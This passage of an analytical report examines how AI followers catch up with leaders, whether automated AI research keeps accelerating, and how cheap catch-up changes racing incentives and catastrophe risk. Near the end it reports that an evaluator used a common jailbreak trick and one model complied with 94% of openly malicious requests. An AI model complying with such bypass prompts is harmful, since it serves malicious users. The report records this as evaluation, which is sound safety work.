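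Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This share ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast capital. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, 80 depended on the hardware loop and 2 on the flywheel. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with a positive λx and 14.5 years without.

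The cause of the divergence also affects whether a follower can stop it. In one test, the follower began obstructing the leader's research and hardware supply once the leader's income reached five times its own. The strongest obstruction prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs with a negative λx, but in only 12% of runs with a positive λx. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

### How much the assumptions decide

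The share of runs that diverge depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma spread the values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive λx and were bound to diverge. Of the remaining runs, more than half converged (own arithmetic). The finding that half of all runs end in extreme dominance is therefore weak evidence of how likely that outcome is.

The top of the range comes from a short calculation. Software progress currently doubles effective compute about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader after diffusion:

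0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Nobody has measured what share stays with the leader, so the quarter used here is an assumption. If the share were only a tenth, the result would be 0.21 (own arithmetic). The calculation also assumes the leader pulls away at a constant rate, whereas the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. The calculation and the model agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

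The bottom of the range may understate how fast technology diffuses. At −0.30, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. Sytsma bases that figure on how quickly research knowledge loses value in general. Gan's 13% a month would halve the gap in about five months, which corresponds to a λx of −1.6 (own arithmetic). The short lags between AI models suggest a value closer to Gan's, though methods may spread more slowly through a whole economy than between AI companies.

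The λ values also stay fixed however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers closed a larger share of a wider gap, the gap would become very large but stay finite, rather than growing without limit. The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out alliances, third countries and competition between companies in the same bloc. One American company can take the lead from another without changing the gap between the blocs.

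The model also cannot show how the time lag changes, because it tracks only the differences between the blocs. A hundredfold income gap is a lag of two years if the leader's income grows tenfold a year, but 20 years if it grows 26% a year (own arithmetic).

### Whether automated research keeps accelerating

For λx to stay positive, research by AI has to keep getting faster as the easy improvements run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson asked whether this could happen with a fixed stock of chips. They assume that AI systems can do all the work of AI research. A company could soon run orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers today.

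When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then comes sooner than the last if it needs less than twice as much research as the last one did, and later if it needs more than twice as much. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 and just under 7 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, they take 15 and about 19 months (own arithmetic).

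Eth and Davidson tested which case is more realistic by comparing the growth of software efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. Efficiency probably grew faster, which implies that progress would keep accelerating. They conclude that the first fully automated AI research could produce far better systems within months.

They see two main obstacles. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. They expect better algorithms to make experiments and training runs cheaper and faster. But the stock of chips grew during the period they studied, so if we count only researchers, we may attribute progress to them that also depended on running more experiments.

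In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues include computing power in research effort and do not assume full automation. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, so one more ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 ECI points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, this is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think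 the gain per point is rising.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. The 6.5 points come from a fit across models that probably includes some of the effect of better methods. Ho and colleagues' slope gives about 3.9 points. If algorithms improve faster than threefold a year, the return to research is higher and the threshold is lower.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold at 6.5 points | Threshold at 3.9 points |
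|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 26% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 16% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 12% |

All the thresholds except the 15% are this report's own calculations. The threshold is clearly below 9% only with both 10-fold progress and the higher slope. Since the 10-fold figure is a catch-up rate, it probably overstates the progress available to a leader. So the feedback is most likely still too weak, though nobody can say with confidence by how much.

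### What companies and evaluators measured in 2026

Anthropic said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic based the share on ratings by its own models, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (own arithmetic). At the time, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

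METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, published a higher estimate on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

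These results are stronger evidence than a company's own statement, but outsiders can't check them fully. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. Fully autonomous work did not yet drive progress, though METR saw signs that it might soon matter more.

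The estimate is far below what staff report. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Faster coding speeds up only part of research, which also involves waiting for experiments and choosing what to try.

METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's lead is not yet widening by itself. If AI use accounts for 80% of the speed-up and Anthropic's models gained 15 to 18 ECI points over the year, each point raised research speed by about 3%. The lead would need 5% per point to widen by itself at twice the old pace of the frontier, and 11% at the old pace (own arithmetic). Slower diffusion could close the smaller gap. If d were 6% a month instead of 13%, the threshold at the faster pace would be between 2 and 3%.

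A measured speed-up doesn't show whether the process has become self-sustaining, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements build up from one development cycle to the next. A company can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

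### What followers get back

Followers also automate their research, with models only a few months older than the leader's. If a year of progress makes research 1.9 times as fast, a follower six months behind has a model that makes its research about 1.4 times as fast. The leader's models then give it a speed advantage of about 1.4 times over the follower, rather than 1.9 times (own arithmetic).

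Computing power makes a bigger difference than the age of the models. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can run perhaps a tenth as many AI researchers. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the follower's research would run at about a third of the leader's speed even with equally good models. With models six months older, it would run at less than a quarter (own arithmetic). To keep up, the follower would have to make up the difference through diffusion.

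Limits on compute can also stop a leader from steadily widening its lead. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. A leader with automated research would then stall until it had more chips. Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. Progress may therefore come in spurts, and mostly in tasks such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A follower could fall far behind in those tasks while keeping up in others.

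But these limits don't help a follower that has few chips. They leave the compute ratio as the main source of the lead, and a leader with growing revenue can increase that ratio. This is a small version of Sytsma's hardware loop, and it doesn't require self-improving AI. Local opposition slows the loop somewhat, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

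Followers can also learn from any model the leader sells, though not from one it keeps in-house. Knowledge of how to automate research may spread separately from the models. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy at least some of its methods if they knew them.

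## What cheap catch-up does to the incentives to race

A follower that can copy a new capability cheaply in six months has less reason to pay the full cost of developing it today. Cheap catch-up also changes how much a leader earns from an advance and how soon it needs another. Whether this speeds up or slows the race depends mostly on how close the rivals are and how much they gain by being first.

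### Train now or wait

If matching the leader's newest model would cost a follower $100 million in compute today, a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year would reduce that to $25 million in six months. Training now is therefore worthwhile only if having the model six months earlier is worth more than $75 million. The table repeats the calculation for other catch-up rates (own arithmetic).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after 3 months | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months | What six months must be worth to justify training now |
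|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $76 million | $58 million | $33 million | $42 million |
| 10-fold | $56 million | $32 million | $10 million | $68 million |
| 16-fold | $50 million | $25 million | $6 million | $75 million |
| 57-fold | $36 million | $13 million | $2 million | $87 million |

Comparing only two dates understates the case for waiting, because the follower can also train at any time between them. If the cost of training falls 16-fold a year, it drops by $21 million in the first month but by less than $7 million in the sixth. A company that would earn $10 million a month from the model should wait about four months, because until then each month of waiting saves more than the model would have earned. Only a company that would earn over $21 million a month should start at once (own arithmetic).

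Waiting has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. The price of running a model at a given level has recently fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, so after six months customers would pay a third to a little under half as much for the same work (own arithmetic). A follower that waits misses the months when prices are highest. Its staff also get less practice at training models, and customers who have built products on a rival's model may not want to switch. Waiting saves this much only on a capability that somebody else has already paid to reach, so a leader can't get the same saving.

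A faster frontier gives followers more reason to wait, because any model they train goes out of date sooner and has less time to earn back its cost. A follower with little money might then do best to skip a generation of models and aim for the next. The measured lags of four to eight months are consistent with deliberate waiting, but also with followers going as fast as they can.

### What an advance earns the leader

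A leader might earn $100 million a month while it alone has the best model, and $20 million a month once a follower has matched it. Each month alone at the top is then worth an extra $80 million. If followers catch up in six months, an advance is worth $480 million, and the leader needs two advances a year to stay ahead. If they catch up in three months, an advance is worth $240 million, and the leader needs four a year.

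The leader's response depends on how much an advance costs. At $200 million, every advance still earns more than it costs, so the leader raises its research spending from $400 million to $800 million a year and keeps less profit. At $300 million, an advance no longer earns back its cost, and the leader does better to share the market. All of these figures are our own calculations. Cheaper catch-up can therefore speed up a leader whose advances cost little compared with what they earn, and slow down one whose advances barely cover their cost. Since each step at the frontier multiplies the compute required, leaders will gradually move towards the second case unless their methods or revenues improve fast enough.

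The example exaggerates how much a leader loses when a follower catches up. Customers don't all leave on the same day, and the leader can also use its best model in its own research.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Economists have studied a general version of this problem for decades. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two companies each, which are either level or one step apart. Level companies do research to get ahead, and a company that is behind does research to catch up. The follower also has a constant chance h of catching up by copying, which costs it nothing.

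The model measures a company's research effort as its chance of moving up a step in a given period. In equilibrium,

effort of each level company, n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

effort of a company that is behind = √(h² + n² + 2π) − (h + n)

Here π is the profit of a company that is one step ahead, and c is the strength of competition. If two level companies compete away all their profits, c is 1. If they collude perfectly and each gets half of what a leader would earn, c is 0.5.

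Stronger competition makes level companies try harder and a company that is behind try less. With π at 0.5 and no copying, moving from full collusion to full competition raises the effort of level companies from 0.71 to 1, because they now earn nothing while tied. It lowers the effort of a company that is behind from 0.52 to 0.41, because that company can only win a tie, which now earns nothing (own arithmetic). Aghion and colleagues call the first the "escape-competition" effect and the second the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

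A study of 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, which measured innovation by patents and competition by profit margins, found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell. The peak was near the middle of the sample, so the same increase in competition could raise innovation in one industry and lower it in another. To check that competition was the cause, the study used privatisations and other policy changes that affected some industries before others. Industries whose companies were closer in technology innovated more at every level of competition.

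The copying rate h is the more interesting quantity for catch-up in AI. The next table applies the formulas with π = 0.5 and full competition. The frontier moves only when the two companies are level and one gets ahead, so its pace depends on how often they are level and on their effort when level (own arithmetic).

| Copying rate, h | Effort of each level company | Effort of a company that is behind | Share of time level | Pace of the frontier |
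|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 94% | 0.23 |

Easier copying makes every company try less hard. At first the frontier still speeds up, because copying keeps returning the companies to a tie, where they compete hardest. Past a certain point, the loss of effort outweighs this effect and the frontier slows. Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001) found the same pattern in a more general version of the model, where a little imitation almost always helps growth and too much reduces it.

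The part of the model about close rivals fits the leading American companies fairly well. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 after a month, and none of the leaders can count on staying ahead for long. The part about the leader fits less well, because in the model a company stops doing research once it is ahead. Aghion and colleagues assume that if the leader took another step, the follower would immediately get the leader's previous step for free, so the leader would gain nothing. AI leaders do keep doing research, and a two-step lead is worth more to them than a one-step lead. Both companies in the model also have the same research costs, whereas an AI follower may have a tenth of the leader's compute.

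### What laggards do

Disk drives are a well-studied case of a technology race because makers competed on storage capacity and outsiders could see who was ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. He controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing and the turnover of companies.

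When a leading maker of hard disk drives releases a new drive, it partly replaces sales of the company's old one, while a laggard's new drive takes sales from other companies. Igami (2013) estimated how much this matters, using data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established companies innovated later than new entrants, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. The fear of replacing their own products explained at least 51% of the delay.

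That fear should be weaker in AI. A leading AI company also replaces its own model when it releases a better one, but if rivals can match the old model within months, holding back the new one protects the old one's sales for only that long. Fast copying removes much of what made established disk-drive companies slow. Laggards' advantage may therefore carry over to AI only in part, especially since AI laggards also have fewer chips.

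A follower that is far behind might change the kind of research it does. In the model in *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016), companies choose between a standard approach and a "crazy" one. The standard approach usually works but costs a follower more the further it falls behind, while the crazy one rarely works but costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy approach. This is one more reason to expect unusual ideas from developers short of compute, though most of those ideas will fail.

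Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, provide some evidence on AI itself. They used LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, from March 2024 to September 2026. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, Raman and colleagues compared each new model's improvement in a category with the developer's previous distance from its best rival there:

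improvement = 0.48 × previous gap + developer's usual result in that category + the category's general trend + residual

A 10-point larger gap went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The relation was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models. Noisy scores drifting back towards the average did not seem to explain all of it. Developers caught up mainly where they were weak, and less where a rival was unusually strong.

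This is at best weak evidence against the idea that laggards get discouraged. Developers that gave up would have released few models and so would not be among the 12. The equation also compares a developer's gap with its own usual gap in the same category, so it shows where developers improve but is less informative about whether a company that is behind everywhere tries harder. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition caused the pattern, and cheap copying could produce it even if every developer's effort stayed the same.

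The ratings have also drawn closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's rating advantage over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points behind still wins 36% of comparisons (own arithmetic). People may find it hard to tell apart two good answers to an everyday question, in which case the ratings would converge even if the leader's advantage on longer tasks were growing.

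Customers' behavior may affect the incentive to race more than ratings do. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic that Raman and colleagues could match to ratings. Usage also became more spread out, as the effective number of model developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. So a model doesn't need to be the best to find users, although it does need to be close. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and they are only part of the market.

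### Wider access and the same leaders

Even when followers catch up this cheaply, new capabilities need not start coming from many more places. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into a single quantity, the performance that a given amount of money buys. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

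When this efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and the largest developers benefit from it too. If a capability requires a level of performance that nobody can yet afford, rising efficiency lets the largest developer reach it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually a single researcher, by which time the largest developer has moved on to something else.

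At the catch-up rate of 16 estimated earlier, a capability that first cost $1 billion costs about $60 million a year later and $4 million after two years. If better software cuts the compute needed at the frontier 6-fold a year, every developer that holds its training compute steady gains about 7 points a year on the ECI, so the ECI gap between developers with large and small budgets stays the same (own arithmetic).

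Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets the same efficiency gains and keeps spending the same amount. When they relax these assumptions, they mostly find further advantages for the leaders. Large developers have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI published how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Followers can narrow the gap with savings of their own, such as distillation, but they can't copy a capability that nobody has yet.

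When rivals can catch up cheaply, the leader can charge a high price for each new capability only briefly, and then needs another to replace it. How well this works depends on what people use the models for. Once models could recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly, better models had nothing left to add, and small developers caught up for good. In financial trading or a lawsuit, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a slightly better model can keep giving its user an advantage. Where better models stop adding value, the leader may still keep customers in other ways, for example by building the model into products they already use.

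### Why companies race faster than they would together

Companies have so far been rewarded for speed with money, but if faster development also raises the risk of a catastrophe, they have a reason to slow down, and each may give it too little weight. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three equally advanced companies as AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

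Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a company accepts it. He expresses this hurdle as a reduction in the cumulative hazard, roughly the total chance of catastrophe while that chance is small. If one rule binds everybody, a month's delay costs only the wait for future profits, at a discount rate R of 0.25% a month. Nobody loses ground to anybody else. A company that slows down alone faces a higher hurdle:

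racing hurdle = N × R + κ × (N − 1) × P

N is the number of companies, P is the prize's share of the industry's total future value, and κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. The first term is multiplied by N because a company that slows down alone removes only its own part of the hazard. With three companies, it removes a third, so it wants three times as much safety for the same wait. The second term is what the company gives up in the contest. With κ at 7.5% a month and P at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and Gan calls the gap between the two hurdles the racing wedge.

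| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| The same, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
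| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the table illustrates a mechanism and isn't a forecast. Gan also chose κ so that three racing companies would spend exactly 50% of their compute on research. The size of the contest term therefore follows from that assumption and isn't evidence that prizes drive real companies. The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest term first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after making each company count the whole hazard from its own research closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of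 κ gives the assumed speed, presumably because impatience alone would make the companies go faster.

Cheap catch-up would have two opposing effects in this model. It should make a head start matter less, because a rival who arrives a few months later can still win the customers. That lowers κ, and the table shows how strongly a lower κ slows the race. But it also lets more companies reach the frontier, and each extra rival raises the hurdle, from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan's result on the number of companies holds if a larger industry is no more dangerous at the same research share. If every added company instead brings its own full hazard, each company may choose to go slower, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

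If every company publishes its findings immediately, catch-up is instant and the race ends, because all of them work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each company's research then advances the whole industry, so each one takes the whole hazard into account and slows to the pace of the common rule. In the formulas of Aghion and colleagues, companies also lose interest in research as copying gets easier. Economists count this as a loss in ordinary industries, but slower research is the benefit of easy copying in an AI race.

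Real releases differ greatly from this. A company that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. Most companies also keep some research private, and they have a reason to speed up that part. Published findings also reach foreign companies, which Gan's model leaves out. Releasing finished weights months after the research behind them widens access to an older capability but does little to change who gets the next one first.

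The model has no followers in the usual sense, because all three companies start level. Each company also fixes its research share in advance, so none can react when a rival pulls ahead. The companies earn nothing from customers during the race, although in reality current revenue pays for the next training run. These are serious omissions for predicting the pace, but the central point doesn't depend on the model's numbers. A company that slows down alone bears the whole loss from falling behind and gets only part of the safety benefit.

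### Protecting a lead or giving it up

Export controls on chips and limits on distillation are both meant to lengthen a leader's advantage, but chip controls give a follower more reason to wait, while limits on distillation give it more reason to do its own research now, if it can afford to. If chip controls doubled the price a follower pays for compute, the $100 million run would cost $200 million now and $50 million in six months, so waiting would save $150 million instead of $75 million. If limits on distillation lowered the catch-up rate from 16 to 10, the run would cost $32 million after six months instead of $25 million, so waiting would save only $68 million (own arithmetic).

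Either policy lengthens the time that only the leader has a new capability, so each advance earns more and the next one is less urgent. That could allow the leader to be more cautious, or it could make racing more profitable. Which happens depends largely on whether other companies in the same country are close behind, since neither policy holds them back.

Anthropic makes the fullest case for a long lead. In its essay on 2028, it argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. If the American lead were 12 to 24 months, it says, China would not match an important American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would have time to set rules. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the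 United States is far ahead. It says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. When CAISI used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The essay proposes that Washington close gaps in the chip controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic would gain commercially from all three, because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict and could sell to foreign governments that choose American AI. Its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the worry about close races agrees with what economists find when rivals are level. But the same worry applies to races between American companies, and none of the three proposals would slow those. All the companies in Gan's model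 are American, so a longer lead over China doesn't change the racing hurdle. Amodei's later call to pace the frontier does address races between American companies, but it would need rivals to cooperate.

Secrecy is the only protection a company can adopt without anyone else's help. It gives the leader more time before rivals catch up, but it makes agreements with them harder. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that share the risk of a disaster. In that work, it is harder for both companies to hold back when capabilities are hidden. A company that can't see how far its rival has got may prefer to assume that the rival is far along.

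Open release does the opposite. A company that only wants to use a recent model can download one instead of choosing between waiting and training its own. Outside researchers can also examine the model. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, nobody can take back released parameters, and the developer can no longer enforce limits on their use. They want governments to concentrate on the largest developers, who will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, and to build defences before others catch up. A shorter lag leaves less time to do this. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private.

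Joint pacing is meant to remove the reward for speed. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Because the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before, though audits might make it safer. The model suggests that if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It also suggests that the companies would give up some of the added safety by racing harder, with 75% of their compute instead of 50%.

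In the model, one company acting alone reduces the risk a little. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three. A common rule also has legal problems, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Gan thinks regulators could treat standards for safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

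### Whether going fast serves the racer

Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) disputes the assumption behind most of these proposals that each company or country gains by getting there first. Many companies are building AI as fast as they can, but this doesn't prove that speed is their best move, even from a selfish point of view. Similarly, a room full of champions playing chess is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Grace compares the AI race to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

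The distinction matters because some people use the word "race" to defend taking risks that fall on everyone else. Others use it to argue against seeking an agreement, since they presume that rivals would lose too much by stopping. Both arguments hold only if speed is in each racer's interest, and the fact that they are racing doesn't prove that it is.

Gan's calibration tacitly assumes that racing is sensible. It starts from companies that race with half their compute, then works out how strong the contest must be to justify that. Grace would presumably answer that the companies might be mistaken. Gan's model gives her doubt some support, since the three companies in it would nearly stop racing if there were no reward for arriving first. Her short essay argues only that racing might be a mistake, and it would not persuade a company that thinks the danger is small and the prize is large.

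Cheap catch-up somewhat weakens the incentive to race. A company that lets a rival go first can often match its capability within a year for a fraction of the price, and by then it may also know what hidden dangers the capability carried. It therefore loses less by holding back than talk of a race suggests, as long as the winner can't use its lead to shut others out. Holding back doesn't protect it from a disaster that strikes everyone, however, and a company that believes its rival will take that risk anyway may still prefer to be in front.
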